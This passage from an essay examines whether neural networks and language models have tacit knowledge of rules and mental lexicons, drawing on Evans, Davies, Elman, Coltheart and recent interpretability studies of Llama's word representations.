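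Evans also mentioned experiments on speech perception. In the click test, devised by the phonetician Peter Ladefoged and the psychologist Donald Broadbent, listeners hear a click during a sentence and report where it came. Their errors can indicate the units in which they hear the sentence. A word-by-word speaker must hear Fa as containing a, whereas the other speaker could hear it as one unbroken sound.

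As Evans acknowledged, none of this evidence strictly refutes the longer theory, but together it could make that theory very implausible. The different kinds of evidence can also support different conclusions. Suppose a speaker has a learning mechanism that works word by word but stores its results as a hundred separate entries. She would understand Hf, If and Jf as soon as she had heard Ff and Gf, but she could later lose any one of them by itself. Her learning would show only how she acquired her competence, so we would have to look at her losses to see what it now consists in. The difference matters for a neural network because only the weights remain after training.

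Evans agreed with Wright that attributing tacit knowledge to a speaker doesn't by itself explain how she understands a new sentence. Saying that ten reactions have a common cause gives the form of the explanation but doesn't identify the cause. He thought the attribution could still be part of a real explanation. The speaker heard the words of the new sentence in other sentences, acquired a state for each word as a result, and now uses those states together. A hundred separate states, one for each sentence, can't be part of that explanation, because what she heard before wouldn't explain why she has the state for the new sentence.

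### Davies's three conditions

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge in roughly this sense. Budding explains Davies's conditions with a toy network that completes prompts about tourist sights with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

His condition of semantic description is that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. The toy network meets it easily, because its prompts are about sights and its answers are names of cities.

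Tacit knowledge mainly requires causal systematicity. Prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" form a pattern because the same fact makes "Paris" the right answer to each. The network is causally systematic relative to this pattern if a single mechanism, the causal common factor, mediates all the transitions from prompt to answer. A different mechanism would mediate the transitions for prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each prompt with its answer would have no such mechanism. This gives Quine's question an answer, at least in principle, because the rule belongs to the network if the pattern in its behaviour has a matching cause inside it.

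Davies counted a shared part as a causal common factor only if it takes the system from inputs to outputs in accordance with the pattern. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, quotes a later paper in which Davies wrote that it is not enough for a mechanism to appear as "a component somewhere along the way". For instance, all of a computer's answers depend on its power supply, but the power supply doesn't explain why the computer answers prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris".

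Davies's remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires all inputs of one semantic type to share some physical property that determines how the system processes them. "Syntactic" here does not refer to grammar. In the toy network, every prompt about the Eiffel Tower might produce the same pattern of activation at the input, and that pattern would trigger the right mechanism. Without such a property, the system could not send all those prompts to the same mechanism.

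Davies denied that networks with distributed representations, in which many units jointly represent each item, meet this condition. In the standard example, from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, such a network represents coffee differently depending on whether the coffee is in a cup, in a jar or with sugar. The patterns resemble each other, but they have no common part that we could identify as the representation of coffee. So nothing ensures that inputs about coffee all engage the same mechanism, and Davies concluded that these networks lack tacit knowledge of the relevant rules.

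*Connectionism, Competence, and Explanation* (Clark, 1990) describes a standard view among connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, that leads to much the same conclusion. On this view, a theory such as a grammar describes an idealised part of what the network does, but explicit or tacit knowledge of the theory is not why the network does it. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" model in which one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, does embody that knowledge.

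The coffee argument seems inconclusive, because patterns that have no identical part can still have a property in common. A linear probe tests for this kind of property. If the coffee patterns all lie on one side of the probe's boundary, they share that property however much they differ otherwise, and a single mechanism in the network could respond to it. Whether any mechanism does is an empirical question that the differences between the patterns don't settle. Davies's strict condition also awkwardly puts a distributed network that handles new cases well in the same class as a look-up table.

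### Networks trained on sixteen and seventeen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built two small networks to show how different distributed storage is from the way we ordinarily think about beliefs. We assume that beliefs are separate states, and that one can play a part in an inference while another doesn't. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he infers that the butler is lying, he may have relied on either belief or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which.

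Their Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on sixteen propositions, ten true ones such as "Dogs have fur" and six false ones such as "Fish have legs". Each proposition had a sixteen-digit code, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the rest. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

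The network's knowledge consists of 68 weights, one for each connection from every input unit to every hidden unit and from every hidden unit to the output, and 5 biases, which the hidden and output units add to their totals. Ramsey and colleagues found no part of it that stored any particular proposition. Each answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which contributes to many answers. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and the differences didn't correspond to the added fact in any systematic way, whereas in a traditional computer model of memory a researcher could point to the item that stores the extra proposition.

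So they thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in one of the network's answers. They also saw no feature, describable in the language of connectionist theory, that all networks storing this information share. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them don't exist, but they took no position on whether human memory does work this way.

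Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated the reply that each belief might be the activation pattern that a proposition produces. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" gave the four hidden units the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. They answered that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas the pattern lasts only while the network processes the proposition, and the network can have only one such pattern at a time. If the belief is instead a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one can't be active while the others are inactive. They conceded that propositions might be stored separately in some way that nobody had noticed, as a computer may scatter the parts of a document over its memory and still be able to delete one sentence. Finding such a scheme would seriously undermine their argument.

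Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attacked the assumption that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Their counterexample was a network that Egan describes as very simple and distributed, and in which one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument can reply that anything causally separate in such a network isn't truly distributed. But unless there is an independent test of whether a representation is distributed, this reply makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

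Clark replied to the claim that such networks have nothing in common. Researchers can cluster the activation patterns that a network produces by similarity. Networks that start training from different random numbers may end up with very different weights but still produce much the same clusters, so they may be clearly similar at a higher level of description. This answers the claim well, but it doesn't help with Clouseau, because two networks could group their inputs in the same way without there being any fact about which stored belief led to a particular answer.

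Egan's own objection is more general. Even if no separate part of the network represents a proposition, the representation could still have a causal role unless causes must be separate parts. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that they must be, and in other sciences a state that is distinct at one level of description often has no distinct counterpart at the level below.

Evans's word-by-word speaker doesn't have a separate state for each sentence either. Her twenty states serve all hundred sentences, and the two she needs to understand Fa also help her understand eighteen others. So a network can lack a separate store for each proposition and still have tacit knowledge of the rules from which the propositions follow. Network A even has a modest common factor at its first step. The code for "dogs" is 11000011 in every proposition about dogs, so it always adds the same amount to a given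 hidden unit's total, whatever the rest of the proposition is. After that, its contribution mixes with those from the rest of the proposition. The correct answer about cats' legs is the kind of evidence Evans asked for, though the network may have relied on the overall similarity between cats and dogs in its training set. Ramsey and colleagues argued from the weights and from a comparison of trained networks, but finding out which answers have a common cause would require damaging the network and seeing which answers fail together.

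### Budding's weaker condition

Budding accepts semantic description and causal systematicity as Davies defined them but thinks that syntactic structure is too strict for language models. She instead requires only that a model map semantically similar inputs to nearby regions of its input space. She says the embedding layer does this by turning each word into a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings and to get similar lists. She claims that this nearness lets the network recognise related inputs and steers them into similar processing, so it plays the role Davies gave to an identical property. She adds that it is hard to confirm that the processing is the same. Her evidence is indirect and comes mostly from an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights to change one fact and found that its answers to paraphrases changed too.

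The coffee objection is in one way easier to answer than Budding suggests. A transformer looks up the same list of numbers for "coffee" whether the next word is "cup" or "jar", apart from the position information some models add. So for a repeated token, even Davies's original condition holds at the input. The differences Smolensky noticed appear in later layers, as attention brings in the context. Paraphrases are harder to account for, because "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Parisians once wanted to pull down" have few tokens in common. If the model treats them alike, it must bring them together after the embedding layer. Budding mentions findings that activations reflect meaning at various stages of processing, and these are more relevant to paraphrases than the embeddings of single words.

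At any layer, the distance between two inputs' activations doesn't determine whether the inputs share a mechanism. Suppose that activations consisted of two numbers, and that one unit responded when the first was above 1 and another when it was below 1. Inputs with activations (0.99, 0) and (1.01, 0) would be only 0.02 apart but engage different units. Inputs with activations (2, 0) and (2, 50) would be 50 apart but engage the same one.

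A defender of nearness could answer that real networks rarely have such sharp boundaries just where it matters. If a network's response f never changes by more than L for each unit of distance, then for any inputs x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

and inputs that are close enough must receive similar outputs. The same reasoning applies to each layer, so the activations along the way will be similar as well. That is some reason to expect similar processing, but it depends on L being small and the inputs being very close. Related words often aren't close enough. "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings, but a network that answers questions about capitals has to tell them apart. If nearness by itself were enough for a common cause, the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate might well end up with the same one.

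Similar outputs also raise Quine's problem again. A network could memorise every prompt separately, place related prompts near one another, and respond similarly to neighbouring prompts because their separate entries happen to agree. Two prompts also don't meet Davies's stricter standard just by passing through the same layers, since every prompt does. Something in those layers has to handle the prompts about the Eiffel Tower as a group.

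Budding's own test for causal systematicity is better than nearness. If prompts about the Eiffel Tower have a causal common factor, changing it should change the answers to all of them without changing the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. In a network that had memorised its prompts one by one, changing the entry for one prompt would affect only that prompt. The test relies on Evans's evidence from loss, except that the researcher causes the damage and can repeat it. Its result counts for or against a shared mechanism whether or not the inputs were near each other. So it seems better to treat nearness as a clue to where a shared mechanism might be than as a condition for tacit knowledge. Budding cautions that such mechanisms may share units or extend over several layers. A real network may therefore be causally systematic only to a degree, and more so for some facts than for others.

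### Tacit for the observer and tacit in itself

Budding also distinguishes knowledge that is tacit for an observer from knowledge that is tacit in itself. The more interpretation an observer needs to find a rule, the more tacit it is for that observer. Knowledge is tacit in itself if the structures that guide the system's behaviour can't be described in terms of meaning, even in principle. Her example is a network that has learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. If researchers need special tools to find where it encodes the rule, its knowledge is tacit for them. But the knowledge is explicit in itself, because what they find can in principle be described and interpreted. She notes that whether knowledge is tacit in itself also depends somewhat on the available concepts, because a structure with no description in everyday words might have one in a technical vocabulary.

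The distinction is useful because it separates the researcher's progress from changes in the network. Better tools may let her find a rule in an afternoon rather than months, but they don't change how the network works.

"Tacit in itself" is more doubtful, because it would exclude Evans's own example. The state behind the word-by-word speaker's grasp of the name a can be described as corresponding to the axiom "a denotes John". Budding's distinction would therefore make her knowledge explicit in itself, although Evans introduced such states to explain what tacit knowledge is. It would also give a circuit built to add numbers explicit knowledge of addition, because an engineer can say what the circuit does. Kirsh's measure avoids this result because it concerns the system's own use of the information, and Cummins would say that the circuit only executes the rule. It therefore seems better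 to keep "tacit" in Evans and Davies's sense, and to treat whether anyone can describe the common cause as a separate matter.

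## Whether knowing a word requires an entry for it

Evans gave his word-by-word speaker one internal state for each name and predicate, but he did not say what such a state contains. The traditional answer is that it contains an entry in a mental lexicon. The linguist Ray Jackendoff described an entry as a small chunk of sound, a small chunk of grammar and a small chunk of meaning. A speaker's entry for "stride" would record how to pronounce it, that it can be a noun or a verb, and that it means a long step. In *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (2009), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman proposed that speakers know all these things without having entries. Elman had built early neural networks that process sentences a word at a time, and he based much of his case on how people read verbs.

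### What an entry for "cut" would have to hold

Readers form expectations about a sentence before it ends, and some of these depend on the particular verb. After "The cop arrested", they expect to learn whom the cop arrested. After "The criminal arrested", they are more likely to read the words as short for "The criminal who was arrested". A lexicon can account for this result if the entry for "arrest" includes what sort of people usually make arrests and what sort are usually arrested.

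Other expectations depend on more than the verb. The psychologists Todd Ferretti, Marta Kutas and Ken McRae showed people two-word prompts and measured how quickly they could then name another word. People named "arena" faster after "was skating" than after an unrelated prompt, but "had skated" gave no significant benefit. This is probably because describing skating in progress brings to mind where it happens, whereas describing it as finished directs attention to its result. If the entry for "skate" listed typical places, the grammar of the sentence would somehow have to switch that list on and off.

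Readers also take into account at once who is acting, since a surgeon and a lumberjack cut very different things. In a then unpublished experiment, people slowed down when they read that a mechanic, rather than a journalist, had checked the spelling of his latest report. Recordings of their brain activity showed the effect at the word "spelling" itself. In another experiment, people slowed down at "wood" when Susan used scissors to cut it, and at "paper" when she used a saw. The word "scissors" alone did not prime "paper", so a simple association between the two doesn't explain the result. The wider story can override these expectations. Readers normally expect a shopper to save money and a lifeguard to save people, but after a story about a disaster they expect both to save people.

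An entry for "cut" with a line for every such case would need 200,000 lines if there were a hundred kinds of agent, fifty instruments, twenty settings and two aspects (the grammatical forms for ongoing and completed action). A new story could still describe a situation that none of the lines covered. Elman thought this was a worse problem than the number of lines, because nobody could anticipate every context that might matter.

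Elman preferred to take all the information out of lexical entries and do without them. A theorist could instead limit entries to information that holds systematically across whole classes of verbs, but Elman thought systematicity had turned out to be largely a matter of degree, which left no clear place to draw the line. A theorist could also put everything relevant into the entries, but they would then duplicate much of what the speaker knows about surgery, forestry and shopping.

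### Words as inputs to a changing state

What remains is a system whose state changes with each word. Elman used a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and learns to predict the next. Its hidden units receive the current word together with a copy of their own previous activations. Leaving out constants, one step is

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t−1))

where x_t is the code for the current word, h_t is the list of hidden activations after reading it, W and U are tables of weights, and f squashes each total to a number between 0 and 1. The activations h_t then determine what the network predicts. So the effect of a word depends on the word, on the state that the earlier words have produced, and on the weights, which hold what the network has learned about how sentences go.

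Elman trained a small network of this kind, with twenty hidden units, on sentences about people using tools. He then gave it one sentence in which a person used a saw to cut something and another in which a butcher did. The network's states at "cut" differed because it had learned to predict a tree as the next word in the first sentence and meat in the second. Elman called the network far too simple to be more than a conceptual metaphor, but it shows that a system can adjust its predictions to combinations of agent and instrument without an entry for the verb that lists them.

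Such a network may still have entries of some kind. In the usual design each word has its own input unit, so W x_t is the same list of numbers every time "cut" occurs. A defender of the lexicon could call that list the entry. It would be a very thin entry, because it doesn't describe cutting and only supplies a fixed input whose effect depends on the state the network is already in. But it belongs to one word, and the network can't process the word without it. Elman's argument works best against an entry that contains everything a speaker expects, and much less well against a thin entry that gives access to general knowledge about events.

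The speed of the effects doesn't exclude thin entries either. It counts strongly against theories in which the mind analyses a sentence's grammar before consulting knowledge of the world, but a mind with a lexicon could still show these effects if its entries and its general knowledge interacted immediately. Elman acknowledged that he couldn't rule out a variant of the lexicon that would accommodate the findings, and he saw no obvious experiment that would distinguish such a variant from his own proposal. He recommended his view partly because it would lead researchers to look for interactions that the traditional account had discouraged them from expecting.

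### Patients who recognise words they no longer understand

The main evidence for a lexicon comes from a simpler ability, telling words from strings that only look like words. Psychologists test this ability with a task called lexical decision, in which a person sees "leaf" and "leef", for instance, and picks the real word. If she has a lexicon, she can check which string has an entry. Theorists who reject lexicons have usually suggested instead that real words produce a distinctive pattern of activity in the system that handles meaning.

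The psychologist Max Coltheart argued in *Are there lexicons?* (2004) that this suggestion makes a false prediction. If lexical decision depends on meaning, no patient with a damaged knowledge of meaning should do it normally, and neither should a patient who can't get from the printed word to its meaning. Yet researchers had described numerous patients of both kinds who performed normally. He concluded that people recognise words by matching them to stored representations of their forms.

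If he was right, the stored entry is for a word's form. A patient who recognises "stride" as English but can't tell a stride from a shuffle has kept the word's spelling and lost what most people would call its meaning. One could therefore accept a lexicon of forms and still deny that speakers store a list of what words mean. That position would keep most of what Elman inferred from expectations about verbs, but it would conflict with his wish to do without entries altogether.

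### A network that recognises words without a list

Dilkina, McClelland and Plaut (2010) replied in *Are there mental lexicons?* with a neural network that performs lexical decision without a lexicon. It learned 240 items in twelve categories. Each item had four patterns of numbers, which represented its appearance, what people do with it and know about it, the sound of its name, and the spelling of its name. All four connected to a shared set of units, which the researchers called the integrative layer and likened to the front of the brain's temporal lobes. A smaller direct route linked spelling and sound.

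To test it, they presented a string of four letters, removed it, and let activity pass through the network and back to the spelling units. They then added up the activation of the units for those four letters and called the total an orthographic echo. Given a word and a nonword, the network was counted as choosing the one with the stronger echo. The task was hard because the two strings differed only in the spelling of the vowel and were pronounced the same. In 56 of the 116 pairs, the nonword had the more typical spelling for its sound. The undamaged network chose correctly every time, and it also did so with the integrative layer alone, but not with the direct route alone.

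The researchers then imitated semantic dementia, a disease that progressively destroys knowledge of what words and objects are. They removed a tenth of the integrative units at a time, weakened the connections among the rest, and retrained the network a little after each round. The network soon did worse on pairs in which the nonword had the more typical spelling, and eventually it chose the nonword in most of them. The most severely affected patients make the same mistake.

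Defenders of the lexicon have cited a patient known as PC, who had semantic dementia and did poorly at lexical decision. The words he failed to recognise mostly differed from those he failed on in tests of meaning, which suggested that the disease had damaged two separate stores. Dilkina and colleagues found the same pattern in their network, although it had only one damaged store. As the damage grew, its lexical decisions and its answers about meaning got worse together, but not on the same items. Its accuracy at lexical decision depended mainly on how typical a word's spelling was, while its accuracy on meaning depended more on how well the item's appearance fitted its other properties. So failing on different words in the two kinds of test is poor evidence for two stores.

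Another patient, EM, is harder to explain. EM's knowledge of meaning seemed about as badly impaired as PC's, but EM read words aloud and performed lexical decision without impairment. In *A single-system account of semantic and lexical deficits*, an earlier study of five patients, Dilkina and her colleagues had argued that differences in people's experience and in where the damage falls can make a single system look like two. This is plausible for one or two unusual patients but less convincing as their number grows, because an account that can explain both impaired and spared recognition by individual differences predicts little about the next patient. The model does firmly predict that a patient who has lost all knowledge of meaning will not reliably choose oddly spelled words over more typical nonwords, because its direct route was imperfect even before any damage. A patient who did so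 would count heavily against the model.

Brain imaging has not settled the dispute. Dilkina and colleagues cite a study in which lexical decision activated the front of the temporal lobes more than a task about vowels did, within a quarter of a second of the word appearing. This suggests that meaning normally plays some part in recognising words, but Coltheart argued that people can recognise them without it.

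The network shows that lexical decision doesn't require a list of words, though people may still have one. One could also object that training the network on 240 spellings until it chose perfectly made its weights a kind of memory for those spellings. Similar objections arise with language models, whose weights and activations researchers can examine directly.

### Looking for a vocabulary in Llama

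A language model begins by looking up each token of its input in a table that has one entry for each token. But many words are not single tokens. Llama-2-7b, which Meta released in 2023, has a table of about 32,000 tokens. The table has no entry for "stride", which the model receives as "st" and "ride". Any entry the model has for the whole word must be somewhere outside this table.

Many researchers think that the early layers of a model combine the fragments of a word into something that stands for the whole word, a process they call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study of a model that received "Libertarian" as "Libert" and "arian" but had neurons that responded to the complete word.

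Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, investigated which words a model treats as units. They trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from the activations at a single token. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after several layers. At the last token of a long word or a name, their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon became much less accurate at identifying "Star". The researchers suspected that the model overwrites the fragments as it forms a representation of the whole.

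They turned this into an erasure score. Let δ(t, i) be how far the probability that a probe gives to the correct token, i places from position t, falls between layer 1 and layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens that runs from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ_t Σ_i s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where t runs from p to q, i is −2 or −1, and s(t, i) is 1 if the token at t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. The score is high when the model loses track of tokens within the sequence but not of the tokens that came before. In a passage that reads "low bass notes and stride", the score for "stride" rises if the activations at "ride" stop revealing "ride" and "st". It falls if the activations at either fragment also stop revealing "and", or if those at "st" stop revealing "notes".

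That phrase comes from an encyclopedia article about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, where "stride" names a style of piano playing. The word scored 0.315 there, compared with 0.582 for "dramatic". The score suggests that Llama-2-7b grouped the two fragments, but it doesn't show which sense of the word, if any, the model assigned to them.

Feucht and colleagues used the score to cut 500 Wikipedia articles into segments and listed every multi-token sequence that they recovered more than once. For Llama-2-7b, they obtained about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b, they obtained about 900, of which 5% were. Other sequences were phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", and some were fragments that would not appear in a dictionary. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, so more words are single tokens, and the researchers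 suggested that the model therefore groups tokens into longer expressions.

The method also recovered only 1.6% of the words in the Wikipedia articles that Llama-2-7b receives as several tokens, though the model can presumably use far more of them. As Feucht and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has an independent list of the units a model uses, so an odd sequence on the method's list could be a genuine unit or a mistake. A word's absence from the list is even less informative. A fall in a probe's accuracy shows only that a linear probe can no longer find the earlier tokens, which the model may still retain.

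Feucht and her colleagues also argued that the model must have some kind of storage, because nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling". This is right, but the storage need not be a list. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's small network stored all its arbitrary facts about animals in the same set of weights.

### Words that the tests cannot find

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for what they called an inner lexicon. They took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into two or more tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling those tokens, roughly keeping the ones that tend to begin or end words in those positions. A simple classifier compared the activations at each string's last token with those of strings already labelled as words or nonwords. In the middle layers, it distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89%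 accuracy.

The model might only have registered that some tokens often occur together. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, and accuracy dropped to 61%. They concluded that the signal depends on a complete word. The drop makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because at the second-to-last token the model has also seen less evidence of whether the tokens usually occur together. Some of the errors also shouldn't be attributed to the model. For example, the classifier labelled "killy" as gibberish, but few English speakers would recognise it as a word.

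Like the patients' lexical decisions, the 89% shows that something distinguishes words from nonwords, but not that the model understands the words. In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested words individually. They copied the activations from a word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice, putting them where the word should have been. They did this with activations from each layer in turn, and counted a word as decoded if the model wrote it out. The model repeated 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. It repeated the other 22.6% from none, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that those words might not be in the inner lexicon.

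The model may still know these words. It may use a word by drawing on the activations at all of its tokens, without ever representing the whole word at the last one. The next layer may be able to use the activations even if they don't work when someone inserts them at the start of the network. Or the activations may encode the word's meaning but too little about its spelling for the model to write it out. Similarly, a person can remember that a friend plays a small clay wind instrument but not recall the word "ocarina".

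A behavioural test would check whether the model responds appropriately to the word in ordinary text. After "She raised the ocarina to her", a model that knows the word should give "lips" a much higher logit than "feet". The rest of the sentence might already favour "lips", so the researcher should compare this margin with the margin when an invented word replaces "ocarina". She would repeat this with many sentences for each word, and with decoded and undecoded words that are equally common and have equally many tokens. Matching for frequency is essential because a model could easily be worse at both using and repeating rare words. If the undecoded words did just as well, the model would have competence with them that doesn't depend on a state of the kind Kaplan and colleagues looked for. If they did much worse, the result would support the inner lexicon hypothesis.

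A language model's ability to tell words from nonwords can depend on the surrounding sentence. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) used a version of lexical decision to test small language models, with at most about a billion weights. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a word such as "sending" than to a nonword such as "monding". When the strings appeared alone, the best model that reads tokens chose correctly for 87.8% of common words, and the smallest in one family for only 67%. Nearly all of the models exceeded 90% when the word appeared in a suitable sentence, but most scored between 70% and 80% when it did not fit the sentence. A researcher who tested such a model only on isolated words would therefore underestimate its competence in ordinary text. This is roughly what Elman's view predicts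 for a system in which a word is one cue among several.

Models that read single letters picked the real word over an invented one for 97% to 99% of common words, even with no sentence around them. Their input tables have rows only for characters, so whatever lets them tell "sending" from "monding" must lie in weights that also process thousands of other words. Recognising a word therefore doesn't require an entry for it in the input table, and a table full of word fragments may even make recognition harder. Bunzeck and Zarrieß caution that no very large models of this kind were available to test.

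### Fetching a word or building it

Kaplan and colleagues thought the model fetches whole words from its MLPs. They split single-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and found the MLP outputs that resembled the original word's row in the token table. When they deleted those outputs, the share of words they could recover from the activations fell from 85% to 18%, whereas deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect. After splitting country names in two, they found that the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% after random deletions, and to 41% after they deleted the outputs that matched the country's name. So those outputs contribute to the model's use of the word, whether the MLPs stored them or computed them from the fragments.

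Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined this step in twelve models from eight families. They too split words that a model has as single tokens, and measured how closely the activations at the last fragment came to resemble those for the unsplit word. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of split words with the closest resemblance, and 24% of the time in the fifth with the least. Llama-2-7b predicted continuations such as "technology" when "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", but "raft" and "iet" when it was split into "advance" and "d", apparently because the model processed the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

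To find out which parts of the model combine a word's fragments, researchers compared pairs such as "po-or", which the model combined well, and "err-or", which it did not. The last fragment is the same in both, so any difference must come from the first. Copying the output of one early attention module from the well-combined word to the other closed 53% of the gap between them. In pairs with the same first fragment, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying that output closed almost none of the gap, but copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention seems to bring information about the first fragment to the last, where the MLP combines the two.

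Busigin and Pinter argued that the MLP composes the word rather than looking it up. When they multiplied its output by a factor that they raised gradually from 0 to 1, the resemblance to the unsplit word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no jump to suggest that an entry had been retrieved. This inference is weaker than it looks, because they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it, and a stored item added gradually would also have a gradual effect. A better test would change the MLP's input in small steps from one word's fragments to another's and check whether the output changes steadily or switches suddenly. The resemblance was already 0.78 when that MLP contributed nothing, which is better evidence against a single store.

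Their method also leaves out the words that matter most here, the rare words and technical terms that the model always receives in pieces, because these have no unsplit version for comparison. The 22.6% that Kaplan and colleagues never decoded were all words of this sort. Busigin and Pinter add that a split word whose activations don't resemble those of the unsplit version might still work well in some other form.

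Another 2026 study, *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues), applied the repetition test to pieces of words, using the newer and larger model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model receives the name "Layla" as three tokens, "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers could decode "Lay" from the activations at the second token after the first layer, and "Layla" from those at the third token after the fifth layer. They found similar sequences in languages from English to Gujarati, and concluded that a model's inner lexicon can't simply divide strings into words and non-words. If a model forms a repeatable state for "Lay" on the way to "Layla", its ability to repeat a string is not good evidence that it has an entry for that string as a word. It may only show that the model has combined information from several tokens at one position.

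### Whether a soft lexicon is a lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues called the inner lexicon "soft", because the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may store and retrieve the same word in more than one layer. A soft lexicon may have no part that belongs to "stride" alone, so it lacks much of the original idea of a mental lexicon, which was supposed to have a separate entry for each word.

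A model's inner lexicon would deserve the name if it did what a lexicon does. One job of a lexicon is to supply a single item that the rest of the system can use wherever the word occurs, and some of the states that Kaplan and colleagues decoded can do this. They converted such states into new rows for Llama-2-7b's token table, with a little extra training for those rows only, so that the model could read and write whole words it had previously handled in pieces. Its accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text hardly changed, going from 52.2% to 51.9%. But a state that can serve as an entry once somebody saves it in a table need not have come from a stored entry. The model computed these states from the words' fragments, and might have to compute them again each time the words appear.

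A speaker with a lexicon should also be able to lose one word and keep others that are similar in meaning or form. To apply Evans's evidence from loss, a researcher could alter the weights until the model no longer understood "stride" in any sentence, and then check whether it still understood "stroll", "pace" and "bride". Kaplan and colleagues deleted an MLP's output while the model read one word, which doesn't test this because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the model could lose only "stride", something in the weights would be specific to that word, even if it was spread over many layers. If the model always lost other words too, it could still have a mechanism behind all its uses of "stride", but calling the arrangement a lexicon would add little.

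Recent measurements suggest that a word's individual identity is difficult to separate from what it shares with other words. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compares activations in six language models and finds that they reflect both a word's class, such as noun or verb, and its identity. These two components overlap far more than they would by chance, and the overlap increases with the width of the model, although a wider model has more room to keep them apart. The finding is equally compatible with rich entries that include a word's class and with Elman's proposal, since he expected a network without entries to be sensitive to both.

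## Whether a skill rests on a stored rule or model

People usually explain a skill by citing the rule or model they would use themselves. We add numbers by carrying, form "walked" by adding "-ed" to "walk", and find a legal move in a board game by looking at the board. A network that does these things as well as we do may not contain the same rule or model. Psychologists and linguists argued in the 1980s over whether such a skill is evidence of a stored rule, after a small network learned to form the past tense of English verbs.

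### The English past tense

Many children say "went" correctly, then sometimes say "goed" for a while, and finally settle on "went". The traditional explanation is that they first memorise separate forms, then discover the rule of adding "-ed" and apply it too widely, and later learn the exceptions.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), described a network that went through similar stages although nobody had given it a rule. A single layer of adjustable connections linked 460 units representing the sounds of a verb's stem to another 460 representing the sounds of its past tense. They trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular. The network then began to regularise irregular verbs it had previously got right, but it recovered with further training. It also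 formed the past tense of many verbs that were not in its training data. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a learner's behaviour can fit a rule that the learner doesn't store.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), relying partly on the network's errors. It failed on about a third of the 72 new regular verbs. For "jump" and "pump" it gave no answer strong enough to count, and it turned "squat" into "squakt" and "mail" into "membled". A rule that adds an ending to any stem works however odd the stem sounds, but a network that extends endings by similarity of sound can fail on a verb that sounds like few others. Because the network received only the sounds of verbs, it also couldn't give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung". Pinker and Prince objected to the learning stages too. The network started wrongly regularising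 irregular verbs when the researchers suddenly added many regular verbs to its training, and children's vocabularies show no such sudden increase.

These are strong objections to the 1986 network as a model of children, but they don't show that only a stored rule could do better. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a newer network on the same problem. It learned nearly all of its training verbs and gave most new regular verbs the right ending, so the strange errors seem to have come from the 1986 design.

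Better performance doesn't show that the newer network contains the rule, either. It could contain the rule a linguist would state, a different general method that gives the same answers, or a set of partial rules that each work for some verbs. Researchers have since looked inside networks with other skills to see which of these they contain.

### What counts as a world model

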